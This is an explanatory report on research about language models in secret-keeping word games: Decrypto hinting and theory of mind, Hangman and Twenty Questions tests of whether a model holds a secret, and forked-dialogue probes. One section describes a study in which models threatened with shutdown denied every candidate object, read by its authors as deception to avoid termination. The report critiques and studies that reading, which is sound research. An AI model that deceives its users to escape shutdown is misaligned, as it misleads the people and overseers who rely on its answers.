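The hint "Github" saved the team because it makes sense to anyone who can see the keyword *issue*, but much less to someone who has only seen the hint "problem". People who use GitHub, a site for sharing software, report faults there as "issues". A good hint in Decrypto is closely related to the keyword but only distantly related to the earlier hints for it.

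One way to do this is to switch to another meaning of the keyword. Lupu and colleagues give readers the keywords *star*, *jazz*, *thunder* and *plane*, and the hints "two", "clone" and "AC/DC". The answer is 4-1-3, because a geometric plane has two dimensions, GitHub users can both "clone" and "star" a project, and AC/DC recorded "Thunderstruck". The researchers chose "two" and "clone" because they expected many of their readers to know some mathematics and use GitHub. They counted on readers who don't use GitHub to link "clone" to *star* through the clone troopers in *Star Wars*.

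### Why the ally should think about the eavesdropper

The ally might seem to have the easy job of matching three hints to four visible keywords. Lupu and colleagues argue that the best play takes more than that. They start from the Rational Speech Acts model and a holder who wants the ally to understand and the eavesdropper not to. If all the remaining codes are equally likely, the ally's belief in a code *w* after the hints *h* should be

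L₁(w | h) ∝ L₀(w | h)^(αβ) × (1 − E(w | h))^(αε)

As before, L₀ is a literal listener's belief, E is the eavesdropper's belief, β is the weight on being understood, and ε is the weight on avoiding interception. The second factor lowers the ally's belief in any code the eavesdropper would easily find, since a careful holder of that code would have chosen different hints.

Suppose the hint is "fusion", which fits both *star* and *jazz*, and the record for *jazz* already contains "saxophone" and "blues". The eavesdropper would probably connect "fusion" with those words. Say it assigns a probability of 0.8 to the number for *jazz* and 0.2 to the number for *star*. With α, β and ε all equal to 1, the ally should weight *star* by 0.5 × 0.8 and *jazz* by 0.5 × 0.2, which makes *star* 80% likely. On the last turn, if there has been no interception, ε is 0 and the ally should treat the two as equally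 likely.

The ally needs the value of E that the holder had in mind when choosing the hint. The ally therefore has to estimate what the holder believes about the eavesdropper's beliefs, an ability psychologists call second-order theory of mind.

The argument assumes a holder who takes the eavesdropper into account. If the holder instead says the first word that comes to mind, "fusion" is as likely to mean *jazz* as *star*, and an ally who reasons as above will be wrong half the time despite being quite sure. Lupu and colleagues suggest that an ally who is unsure about the holder should average over the kinds of holder it might be playing with. Their results suggest that language models often choose hints without considering the eavesdropper.

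### Models against models

Lupu and colleagues had four language models and two word-vector programs play every role. The word-vector holder picks each hint at random from the 16 nouns closest to the keyword, leaving out any closer to another keyword. The ally matches each hint to the nearest keyword, and the eavesdropper compares the new hints with the average of the earlier ones. Each combination of players played a set of 32 games three times.

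The table shows how often the eavesdropper won by interception and, in brackets, the average game length in turns. Each team consisted of two copies of the same player.

| Team | Llama 3.1 8B listening | Llama 3.1 70B listening | GPT-4o listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 48% (7.0) | 85% (6.0) | 99% (4.7) |
| GloVe | 38% (7.3) | 85% (5.4) | 94% (4.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% (5.2) | 89% (3.8) | 92% (3.5) |
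| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% (5.9) | 98% (4.0) | 100% (3.4) |
| GPT-4o | 77% (5.8) | 96% (4.2) | 100% (3.6) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71% (5.8) | 95% (4.3) | 98% (3.9) |

The eavesdropper has no earlier hints to study on the first turn, so a game is unlikely to end by interception before the third. The Llama 70B teams lasted an average of 3.4 turns against GPT-4o, so GPT-4o was decoding their hints almost as soon as it had earlier ones to compare them with.

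The language models had little trouble understanding each other. With GPT-4o as the ally and any of the four language models as the holder, at most 1% of games ended in miscommunication. Llama 8B was the weakest ally, with miscommunication ending 10% to 25% of games. As in Codenames, it made little difference whether a model's partner was a copy of itself. The models' hints were so plain that both the eavesdropper and any partner could follow them.

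The word-vector programs lasted longer than every language model, but only with a partner that had similar vectors. When they gave hints to language models, between 34% and 67% of games ended in miscommunication. Most games between Word2Vec and GloVe also ended in miscommunication if the holder could choose from more than 128 nouns per keyword instead of 16. For example, "oil" is the 50th closest noun to "fire" in GloVe but isn't among the thousand closest in Word2Vec.

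Some of the games that Lupu and colleagues print show where the models' hints went wrong. In one, GPT-4o was the eavesdropper and needed one more interception to win. Llama 8B had already hinted at *horse* with "steed", "charger" and "mount", and now added "beast". For *house*, it followed "dwelling", "abode", "mansion" and "residence" with "shelter". In another game, Llama 70B rejected its first ideas as too obvious, replacing "nation" with "community" for *population*, and "toolkit" with "hardware" for *equipment*. Its earlier hints for those keywords were "city" and "machine". The replacements were further from the keywords but still close to these earlier hints, and the eavesdropper could see only the hints.

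The instructions may have encouraged this. They said the eavesdropper shouldn't be able to guess the code, but they also gave the holder a worked example. In it, the earlier hint for *fire* was "heat", and the holder looks for something "related to fire but different" and chooses "flame". For *hat*, the earlier hint was "top" and the new one is "cap". The example never mentions the eavesdropper. Llama 8B's reasoning about *horse* copies the example's wording almost exactly.

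Lupu and colleagues tried 625 combinations of prompts with the two Llama models and found that game length barely changed. That result would rule out the example's influence only if the other prompts contained better examples. But people read the same instructions and gave much better hints.

A team can also survive because the eavesdropper plays badly. In one game, Llama 8B as the holder gave "night" three times and "dark" twice for the same keyword. The eavesdropper, another Llama 8B, matched the new hints "desk", "research" and "haunt" to 4, 2 and 1, but then wrote its guess as 1-2-4 instead of 4-2-1.

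### Ten games with people

Lupu and colleagues also recorded ten games in which pairs of people played against Llama 70B. The people won four of them and lasted 6.9 turns on average. No pair of language models won more than about 5% of its games against the same eavesdropper. Ten games is a small sample, but a team with a 5% chance of winning each game would win four or more out of ten only about once in a thousand tries.

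The researchers then replayed the games with different eavesdroppers, keeping the people's hints and guesses the same. The people would have won only two of the ten games against DeepSeek-R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best eavesdroppers. (The text of the paper puts this at 33%, but its table of results gives 20%.)

In another set of replays, a model replaced the human ally. Two miscommunications end a game, so an ally that lost all ten games that way would have 20.

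| Ally | Miscommunications | Games won | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person (original games) | 11 | 40% | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 12.7 | 17% | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.7 | 7% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 3% | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7 | 3% | 4.7 |
| Word2Vec | 20 | 0% | 2.7 |

Llama 70B almost never misunderstood GPT-4o's hints, but it failed on people's hints in nearly every game. Those hints were harder for everyone, but human partners still understood them about as well as the team needed.

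The replays are somewhat unfair to the models. A person who sees the ally misread a hint will make the next one plainer, but recorded hints are fixed. The people also chose their hints for another person. The comparison shows that these models couldn't step into a human team halfway through, but not how they would do with a human partner who could adjust to them.

### Three tests of theory of mind

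To find out why the models play badly, Lupu and colleagues adapted two classic experiments with children. In the first, a child sees a Smarties box and expects sweets, but it contains pencils. Young children often say "pencils" when asked what they thought was in the box before it was opened. They also expect another child who hasn't looked inside to think it contains pencils.

In the Decrypto version, the researchers ask the eavesdropper to guess the four keywords from the record. In a separate prompt, they reveal the keywords and ask what it had thought they were, to test whether a model can recall its own false belief. In a third, they reveal the keywords and ask what a second eavesdropper who hasn't seen them would think they are, to test whether the model can attribute a false belief to someone else. They count only turns on which the first guess was wrong.

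An answer passes the weak version of either test if it differs from the real keywords. To pass the strong version, it must match the model's first guess. Lupu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, and OpenAI's o1 at high effort. Most did well on the weak versions, with Llama slightly ahead of the newer models. None scored above 10% on the strong versions.

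The strong versions are much harder than the original experiment, in which a child remembers having expected sweets. The researchers prompted the model three times independently, so it couldn't see its first guess later and had to reproduce all four words from scratch. A second eavesdropper might also reasonably guess different words. A low score therefore shows that a model can't reliably predict its own output, which is a different problem from failing to see that someone without the keywords would be wrong.

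In the last test, the one most relevant to hinting, the researchers ask the holder what the eavesdropper will guess after it has given its hints. The eavesdropper found the right code on about 52% of turns. Only Llama predicted interception at anywhere near that rate, while the other four models predicted it on nearly every turn.

Lupu and colleagues call this a double failure. A model that predicts interception every time hasn't considered the eavesdropper's perspective, and if it does expect interception, it should have given different hints. The second failure fits a distinction that Riemer et al. (2025) draw in *Position* between literal theory of mind (predicting what others will do) and functional theory of mind (acting well on those predictions), and a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

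But the rate alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers asked for a single code. If the eavesdropper has a 52% chance of finding the right code on every turn, any other code is less likely, so a perfect forecaster would name the right one every time and be correct 52% of the time. The same reasoning explains how Llama could have the lowest accuracy of the five on this test, even though Lupu and colleagues consider its answers the most sensible. To separate good forecasters from bad ones, the researchers would have to ask for a probability.

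### Treating one's own knowledge as shared

The models' reasoning on the first turn is better evidence, because the eavesdropper has no record yet and can only guess. In one game, the keywords were *hill*, *library*, *material* and *marriage*, and the code was 1-4-3. Llama's hints were "slope", "wedding" and "fabric". It reasoned that the eavesdropper's guess would be more or less random, and predicted 2-3-4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with nearly the same hints, began by listing what the eavesdropper knew, but wrongly included all four keywords. It concluded that a logical eavesdropper would guess 1-4-3. The o1 model made the same mistake.

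Lupu and colleagues then added a reminder to the prompt that the eavesdropper did not know the keywords. o1 repeated this fact in its answer, but then described the eavesdropper thinking of a hill, a marriage and a material, and turning them into 1-4-3 "in some consistent numbering system". An eavesdropper who thought of those three words still could not know their numbers, which o1 took from its own view of the game.

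Psychologists call this the *curse of knowledge*, the difficulty of setting aside what you know when you think about someone who knows less. It could lead a holder to assume the eavesdropper can see everything, so that every hint looks equally unsafe and there is no reason to prefer a subtle one. It could also make the holder forget how much the record reveals and think a plain hint is safe.

Lupu and colleagues stress that the newer reasoning models did worse than the older Llama, and they repeat this in the abstract of their 2026 conference version. They suspect that training on tasks with checkable answers teaches models always to commit to a definite answer, but they didn't test the idea. The difference isn't simply between older and newer models, because GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model and came out two months before Llama 3.1, also predicted interception nearly every time. With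 only five models, the safest reading is that Llama was the exception.

Other studies disagree about whether reasoning helps. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without reasoning on three sets of theory-of-mind questions. The reasoning models did better in every pairing on one set, worse in every pairing on another, and had mixed results on the third. On that third set, which includes questions about what one character thinks another thinks, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 84% at its lowest reasoning effort to 69% at its highest.

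Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning does harm, but some of the answers may have been unfinished. They limited answers to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, and most of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers were 8,000 to 10,000 characters long, about the length at which that limit would cut off English text.

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) found the opposite in a game where players can inform an opponent, lie or pass. Reasoning models did better overall, and their advantage was especially large when the right move was to withhold information. They were also much better at paying to lie only when the opponent already believed the truth. Cooperation may be a separate problem. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) has two players try to settle on the same word, with varying amounts of information about each other, and concludes that models still can't reason robustly about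 what a partner knows.

### Newer models and the curse of knowledge

All the models Lupu and colleagues tested are now old. The best recent evidence comes from role-play, where a model speaks as a character who knows less than the model does. In one scene from *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse, and a character who doesn't know Spanish overhears them. A companion asks the character what the mechanics said. The model understands the Spanish, but the character shouldn't be able to answer.

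Each scene has a twin with a different object and place. Zhang counts how often a reply names the fact from its own scene and subtracts how often it names the twin's fact, so that lucky guesses cancel out. For 11 small and medium-sized open models, the difference was 67 percentage points when the character couldn't understand the speech and 72 when the character couldn't hear it.

When Zhang asked them directly, most of these models could say correctly what the character had understood. In the foreign-speech scenes where they answered correctly, they still leaked at 68 points. Like o1 with the reminder in its prompt, they had the relevant fact but didn't use it.

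The leading commercial models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 leaked at most 1 point in the main tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed below 6. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked 26 points when the scene only listed the languages the character spoke, but 3 points with more reasoning. Current models therefore do not necessarily share the blind spot of o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

However, their good behaviour can depend on small details. When Zhang changed only the layout of the scene description, the open model Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points. A combination of such changes raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21. A model that passes this kind of test in one format may fail it in another, so these results may not carry over to Decrypto, which uses a different prompt format.

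The only reliable remedy was to give the model only what the character could observe. A holder in Decrypto could do something similar by giving its draft hints to a second copy of the model that has the record but not the keywords. If the copy can work out the code, the hints are too obvious.

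## Hangman and Twenty Questions: whether the model has a secret at all

In Taboo, Codenames, The Chameleon and Decrypto, the holder's prompt contains the secret. But in Hangman and Twenty Questions, the holder usually has to pick the secret. A chat model that replies "I've thought of a word" may have picked one and lost it, or may never have picked one.

In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues asked Gemini 3 to host a game of Hangman. Gemini displays a summary of its reasoning, which showed that it had chosen "galaxy", and it drew six blanks. The researchers then asked whether there was an A. "Galaxy" has two, but the summary for this turn gave the word as "jungle", and Gemini replied that there was no A. A player who couldn't see the summaries would not have noticed the change, because many six-letter words have no A.

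ChatGPT and Claude also started games, and all three models later admitted they had no stored word. The admissions are weak evidence because the question included an instruction to "please admit" this if the model couldn't see the word in the conversation. The switch from "galaxy" to "jungle" is much better evidence, although it comes from a single game.

Gemini offered to restart and print a hash, a short code computed from the word. The player could recompute the code at the end to check that the word hadn't changed. But the model couldn't easily get the word back from the code, so it would still need somewhere to keep the word.

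### The impossibility theorem

Baldelli and colleagues argue that no model could do better under these conditions. They define a *public-only chat agent* as one whose reply depends only on the public transcript so far, H, and the player's latest message, x. In symbols, the reply on turn *t* is

yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where π is the agent's policy, which gives a probability for each possible reply. In the games they consider, the agent must privately choose a secret *s* from a set D before the first question. It must then answer every message by a fixed rule R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ). In Hangman, D is a dictionary and R gives the positions of the guessed letter in the word.

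The theorem concerns two properties:

- *Hidden-state consistency* means that, for some fixed secret *s* in D, every reply equals R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ).
- *Public underdetermination* means that, until the game's rules settle the answer, at least one other word in D also fits the transcript.

According to the theorem, no public-only agent can guarantee both. To prove this, suppose that "planet" and "puzzle" both fit the transcript, and the player asks about the letter A. If the secret is "planet", the agent must answer that A is the third letter, and if it is "puzzle", that there is no A. The public-only agent sees the same text in both cases, so it gives the same answer, or chooses between answers with the same odds, and can't guarantee a correct answer in both.

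### Consistent answers without a stored word

The proof has a gap (the analysis in this part is this report's own). It shows that one policy can't be right for both "planet" and "puzzle", but consistency is defined as giving correct replies about only one fixed secret. An agent could play "planet" in every game, storing nothing and working out the same word again on every turn. Its replies would always match "planet", and the transcript would still leave other words possible. This agent has both properties, so the theorem is false as stated.

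The same reasoning does prove a narrower claim. If a public-only agent never gives a wrong answer about its secret, then on every turn the right answer must be the same for every secret it might still have. If, for any two words, the player can ask a question that has a different right answer for each, the agent can have only one possible secret. This is true even before the first question, so the model and the opening message together must determine the word. A public-only agent therefore can't pick a word at random and stick to it. Its word is secret only from players who haven't noticed that it is always "planet" and can't run the same model on the same opening message.

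Real models favour certain words. When Baldelli and colleagues asked the models in their experiments to reveal the word, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b most often gave "planet" and gpt-oss-20b most often gave "python". Qwen3-32B favoured "elephant" and Qwen3-235B favoured "apple".

Wheeler's answerer, who settles on a secret only at the end, can also meet the definition of consistency. In Hangman, this happens when the word named at the end fits all the earlier answers.

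### Forking the game

Baldelli and colleagues tested for commitment with a *forked dialogue*, in which one conversation is copied at a chosen point and the copies continue with different questions. A simple program guessed letters for four turns. It then asked one copy of the model to reveal the word, and asked each of the other copies about one candidate, such as "Is the secret word 'planet'?" The five candidates were the revealed word and four others that fitted the blanks and letters so far. To pass, a model had to say yes to the word it had revealed and no to the other four.

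Forking the dialogue exposes Wheeler's answerer. In an ordinary game, it could deny that the word is "planet" and take that denial into account when asked about "basket". In a forked dialogue, the copy that is asked about "basket" has no record of what another copy answered about "planet", so it can't take that answer into account. An agent that works out the same word every time would still pass the test.

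The table shows the percentage of Hangman games that each model passed, out of 50 per condition.

| What the model had | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public transcript only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Transcript and a retrieval system (four tested) | 0–6 | 6–14 | 2–6 | 2–8 |
| All earlier reasoning traces | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Notepad, edited when the model chose | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 |
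| Notepad, updated after every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

All four models write reasoning traces, but in the transcript-only condition the researchers discarded them. The retrieval systems are existing programs that take notes on a conversation and look up the relevant ones later. In one game, the notes recorded that the player had six lives and wanted to guess H, B and I. They didn't include the secret word, because it had never appeared in the conversation.

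The two notepad rows show results for rewriting the notepad in full each time, which usually worked better than making small edits. The notepad worked best when a separate step updated it after every turn. With Qwen3-32B, letting the model decide whether to update it was hardly better than having no notepad, presumably because the model often failed to write the word down. The notepads usually used fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of the space needed to keep all the reasoning.

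With 50 games per condition, small differences could easily be chance. The researchers repeated the test on gpt-oss-120b with forks after two, four, six and eight turns. The model passed 94% to 100% of the games when it kept its reasoning, compared with 82% in the main experiment. It passed only 8% to 18% when it had just the transcript, and this gap is far too large to be chance.

The low scores are close to what guessing would produce. If a model says yes to each candidate independently with probability *q*, its chance of passing is *q*(1 − *q*)⁴, which is at most about 8%. So although these models have favourite words, they seem to have had little success at working out the same word again in Hangman.

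### How the models failed

Baldelli and colleagues sort the failures into four types:

- *Leakage*: the secret appears in the public transcript before the player asks for it.
- *Over-confirmation*: the model says yes to the revealed word and to at least one other.
- *State substitution*: the model says no to the revealed word and yes to a different one.
- *All denial*: the model says no to every candidate.

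In Hangman, gpt-oss-120b mostly confirmed too many candidate words, while gpt-oss-20b tended to deny them all. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that the smaller model prefers to reject every candidate when it is unsure of the word. A model with no secret might also do this simply because any particular word is unlikely to be right, and its denials can look like lying to protect a secret.

The inconsistency appears only when someone compares the copies, and an ordinary player has just one. Each of the four copies that answer "no" to a different word is consistent with its own conversation. Even a copy that answers "no" to the revealed word may be responding plausibly, since the reveal is not in its conversation.

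### A patient with a hidden illness

The same researchers ran the test on a more practical task. The model plays a patient with a hidden condition, and a medical student tries to diagnose it by asking about symptoms. If the model switches to a different condition halfway through, it could teach the student the wrong lesson, and the mistake could go unnoticed.

The results were less clear than in Hangman. With only the transcript, gpt-oss-120b passed 26% of the tests, well above the 8% that guessing could explain. With Mem0, one of the retrieval systems, it passed 50%, close to the 54% it passed with all its reasoning kept. The Mem0 result is an exception to Baldelli and colleagues' conclusion that the retrieval systems do no better than the transcript alone.

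Mem0 takes its notes from the conversation, so it shouldn't have had access to the hidden condition. The model probably worked out the same condition again in each copy, helped by notes on the symptoms. When gpt-oss-120b revealed its condition, it strongly favored sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. A model that arrives at sarcoidosis afresh every time will confirm it and deny the alternatives. If this explanation is right, sarcoidosis should have been the answer in most of the games the model passed with Mem0, which the researchers could check in their records.

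A model playing a patient that reliably arrives at the same illness, sarcoidosis, would be good enough for one session with a student, but after a few sessions the student would learn to guess it.

Qwen3-32B passed no more than 20% of the medical tests with any method, largely because it tended to name the illness during the conversation. A notepad can preserve the secret but doesn't prevent this. Baldelli and colleagues attribute these disclosures to safety training that encourages openness, but they didn't test that explanation.

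### Adding up the yeses

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, used simple probability to test whether a model commits to a secret. They told a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked whether it was a particular number, repeating this in 200 separate conversations for each of the ten numbers.

If a model picks one number before it hears the question and answers honestly, its chance of saying yes to *i* is just the chance that it picked *i*. It always picks exactly one number, so

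P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

This is true even if the model picks some numbers more often than others. A sum well below 1 means it denies too many numbers, and a sum well above 1 means it confirms too many.

Of the 17 models tested, 11 had a sum of 0.05 or less, and seven of those never said yes in 2,000 conversations. Reasoning models didn't do reliably better. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.64 and OpenAI's o3-mini 0.205, but o4-mini reached only 0.03. When the models did say yes, it was usually to 7, which is also the number people pick most often.

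Huang and colleagues suggest that the models say no because any one number is probably wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because the August 2024 version of GPT-4o said no to both numbers when the researchers gave it a choice between only 1 and 2.

With ten numbers, the same model had a sum of 1.085, but its closeness to 1 seems to be a coincidence, since the sum was 2.18 with three numbers and 0.08 with twenty. The ten-number sum got even closer to 1 when the researchers lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, to 0.1. The model then said yes to 7 about 90% of the time, to 6 about 9% of the time, and almost never to any other number. An agent that plays 7 in every game would give nearly the same answers, so a sum of 1 doesn't prove that a model is keeping a number in mind.

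The experiment also gave the models no chance to commit to a number. The reply "Got it! I've thought of an integer" was the same fixed sentence for every model, so even a reasoning model had no earlier turn in which to pick a number. The results show that these models rarely behave consistently without private state, but they can't show whether a model would use private state if it had any.

### Contradictions in a long game

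Huang and colleagues also tried a version of Twenty Questions with up to 250 questions, each comparing the hidden object with another object. The model would contradict itself if it answered yes to both "Is it heavier than an elephant?" and "Is it lighter than a cat?"

A player answering questions about a fixed object only has to compare each question with that object, while a player without one has to check each answer against everything it said earlier, which gets harder as the game goes on. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after an average of about 41 questions. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200, after an average of about 75.

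The researchers conclude that the main problem is the lack of a stable hidden object. Their own control experiments point elsewhere:

| Help given to GPT-4o | Games with a contradiction, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 173 |
| Correct rankings of the objects | 194 |
| The hidden object named at every step | 158 |
| Both | 145 |

Even when GPT-4o was given the object and had the correct rankings in its instructions, it contradicted itself in almost three quarters of the games. Over 250 questions, a 0.5% chance of a contradiction per question would be enough to produce that rate. For the games without this help, the chance would have to be about 0.8%. Supplying the object seems to have prevented some mistakes, but most probably came from poor comparisons or the difficulty of following such a long conversation.

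In the third experiment, a magic trick, the model has to think of four numbers, write the same four after them, and then move and remove numbers as instructed, setting one aside along the way. The last remaining number always matches the one set aside, whichever four numbers the player started with.

Models answering without reasoning got matching numbers in 0% to 26% of 150 attempts. Reasoning models ranged from 36% for o4-mini to 100% for DeepSeek-R1. But they only had to answer at the end, so they could make up four numbers and work through the whole trick in a single reasoning trace. Huang and colleagues accept that this doesn't show that a model kept the numbers in mind. A model could also pass by ignoring the trick and answering "7" to both questions.

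GPT-4.1 often refused to answer because nobody had given it any numbers. Huang and colleagues count this as an error, but the conversation contained no numbers, and the model's earlier replies claiming to have some were scripted.

### Asking for the secret after every question

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues gave the holder a list of ten numbers or ten objects and told it to choose one secretly. Another model asked yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the holder in the copy which item it had chosen. Neither this question nor the holder's reply appeared in the main game.

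The table shows how often the named item changed from one turn to the next and how many games contained contradictory public answers.

| Holder | Numbers: item changed | Numbers: games with a contradiction | Objects: item changed | Objects: games with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 43% | 11% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6, with reasoning | 29% | 0% | 11% | 5% |
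| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 81% | 38% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 54% | 29% | 27% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 12% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 71% | 0% | 33% | 2% |

(The paper's formula for contradictions counts the games without any, but its discussion treats a high figure as bad. The table follows the discussion.)

GPT-4o named a new number on 43% of turns, yet its public answers never contradicted each other. This is how Wheeler's answerer would behave. A player who looked only for contradictions would have concluded that GPT-4o kept one number throughout.

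The models may not have chosen a target at all, though Luo and colleagues describe the changes as drift away from one. A model that has not chosen a number will still name one if the prompt orders it to reply with an item from the list, and it may name a different one after one more question. This can happen even at temperature 0, the setting used wherever possible, which makes a model pick its most likely answer each time. The same text then gives nearly the same answer, but each turn changes the text.

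The percentages come from only 17 to 41 games per condition, many of which branched off from the same opening questions. Another language model judged whether the answers contradicted each other. Small differences between models are therefore unreliable, but almost every game in every condition had at least one change.

Reasoning had no consistent effect on the changes. Luo and colleagues suggest that models may overthink a simple game, but a reasoning trace can only stabilise the choice if the model still has the trace on the next turn. Luo and colleagues don't say whether the software sent earlier traces back to the model. If it didn't, a holder with reasoning had no more record of its choice than one without.

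They also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, to keep its choice in the number game. The training penalised any change in the probabilities the model gave to the ten numbers when asked which it had chosen. Afterwards, the number it named changed on 14% of turns, down from 37%. But all of the trained model's games still contained contradictions, because it had learned to name the same number more often without learning to answer questions consistently with that number.

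Another version was trained to reproduce the right answers when asked about its choice. It contradicted itself in only 14% of games, but the item it named still changed on 32% of turns. A model that really kept a secret would do well on both measures.

### Whether current products keep the trace

The Hangman results depend so much on the reasoning trace that the software around a model may matter more than the model itself. For developers, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic keep earlier reasoning by default, while Google leaves more of this to the developer. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, Gemini's replies can include encrypted versions of its reasoning, which developers must send back with later requests for the model to keep its full context. A Hangman app that drops them could lose the word, as Gemini did with "galaxy".

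A developer may also have to turn reasoning on. Anthropic says reasoning is off by default in Claude Opus 4.8 but on by default in Claude 5 and later models, with the text hidden.

The 82% to 98% scores in Hangman are the closest results for a current model that writes down its word and receives the reasoning trace on later turns, although they come from older open models. The 2% to 12% scores are the closest for a model that skips the reasoning or loses it. Baldelli and colleagues' models date from 2025, as do the newest models in the other two studies, and we can't tell from their scores which situation applies in today's consumer apps.

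Anyone can try a rough version of the test in a chat app that lets users edit earlier messages. The player starts a game of Hangman, guesses a few letters, and asks for the word. The player then edits that request to "Is the word 'planet'?" and repeats this with other words that fit the blanks. If the model confirms two of them, or denies the word it revealed, no word had been fixed when the player asked.

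## Twenty Questions under pressure: threats and skilled questioners

A model with no stored word may say no to every candidate because it has no word to confirm. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) call the same pattern deception because it appeared when they threatened the model with shutdown.

### Denying every object

The researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B short lists of objects, such as *apple*, *banana*, *orange* and *pear*, and told each model to choose one secretly and keep it for the whole game. After a few general questions, such as "Is it edible by humans?", they split the conversation into identical copies and asked each copy whether a different object from the list was the secret one. If every copy said no, they counted the game as deceptive.

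The system prompt had three versions. The neutral one contained only the rules. Another added that the model would lose if the user got a yes to one of the final questions. The third said that a losing model would be "immediately terminated and shut down". The researchers ran ten lists of three to five objects in every possible order, for 300 games per model and prompt version. The table shows how often the model denied every object.

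| Model | Neutral | Told how it could lose | Threatened with shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 1.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 0.3% | 42.0% |

Reordering a list barely changes the game, so the evidence is closer to ten independent cases than to 300. But the threat raised the rate on all ten lists for both Gemini and Qwen, so the effect doesn't come from one odd list.

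### Whether the denials are lies

At most one of the denials in a game can be false. If the model chose *apple*, the copies that say no to *banana*, *orange* and *pear* are right, and only the copy asked about *apple* can give a false denial.

A model can also deny the right answer without any threat. Huang and colleagues asked models to think of a number, and most of them then said no to nearly every number. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) reports something similar from five games played with ChatGPT Voice in November 2026. The assistant claimed to have picked a five-digit number and told the player how many digits of each guess were right. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility, but when the player guessed 73685, the assistant said that only two digits were right. It had probably lost track of its own answers or never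 had a number.

That explanation fits Marioriyad and colleagues' results less well. Gemini and Qwen never denied everything in the neutral games, where a general habit of saying no would also have shown up. The models also had a record of their choice, because they had to write down their selected object, reasoning and answer on every turn, and each copy received that history. This may be why GPT-4o never denied everything here, although two of the three versions that Huang and colleagues tested denied every number.

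The comparison with the neutral games is therefore good evidence that the threat caused the denials, but it doesn't show that the models lied about an object they still had. Each copy wrote its selected object afresh before it answered, so a copy that was asked about *apple* could have written "pear" and then said no. That would break the rule against changing the object, but the answer would match what the copy had just written, so it wouldn't be a plain lie like writing "apple" and then saying no.

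It's also possible that the models never treated the written object as binding, and that an alarming sentence in the prompt made "no" a more likely answer. The neutral score of 0% doesn't exclude this, because it only means that in every game at least one copy answered yes. A model that answered yes to three objects would get the same score. Marioriyad and colleagues don't report how often exactly one copy answered yes, or whether the written object changed at the fork.

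They define deception "not as a strategic lie" but as a contradiction between the copies' answers. Yet they conclude that deception emerged as an instrumental strategy, which is a stronger claim about why the models answered "no".

The easiest check is to read the saved replies and see which object each copy wrote next to its "no". In a new experiment, the researchers could choose the object themselves and put it in the system prompt, which Kocakir and Ugurdag mention as a simple way to give a model a secret in their game. Any denial of that object would then be false, whatever else the model wrote.

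Threatening shutdown if the user gets a *no* would test whether the models say no to avoid being shut down. A model that lies to survive should then say yes to everything, while one that merely reacts to alarming language should keep saying no. Threatening someone else with an equally severe penalty would show whether shutdown in particular matters. All versions should also explain what counts as losing. The shutdown prompt, as printed, omits this explanation, so the models had to guess which answer would get them shut down.

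### A questioner who adapts

The user in that study asked questions from a fixed script. In *AIDG*, Sakhawat, Sadab and Shahriar (2026) instead had six models question each other in 439 games of two kinds.

In the conversation game, the holder protects a short fact, such as "The spare key is taped under the table". It can be vague or change the subject, but it is not allowed to lie. The questioner has ten turns to get the fact out of it. In half of the games the questioner doesn't know the fact at the start, while in the other half the fact is in its prompt and it only has to make the holder confirm it. Another language model judges whether the holder has given the fact away.

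The other game is a version of Twenty Questions. The secret is one of 100 everyday nouns, and the holder may answer only "yes", "no" or "maybe". The questioner can ask about categories and properties for 15 turns and gets one guess. It loses immediately if it asks a direct question such as "Is it a chair?", which the ordinary game allows.

Sakhawat and colleagues score the models with Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. Each model has one rating for holding, V, and another for extracting, C, and both start at 1500. Before each game, the questioner's expected chance of winning is

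1 ÷ (1 + 10^((V − C)/400))

A questioner with the same rating as the holder should win 50% of the time, and one rated 200 points lower should win about 24% of the time. After the game, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected. In Twenty Questions, games that end early also count for more.
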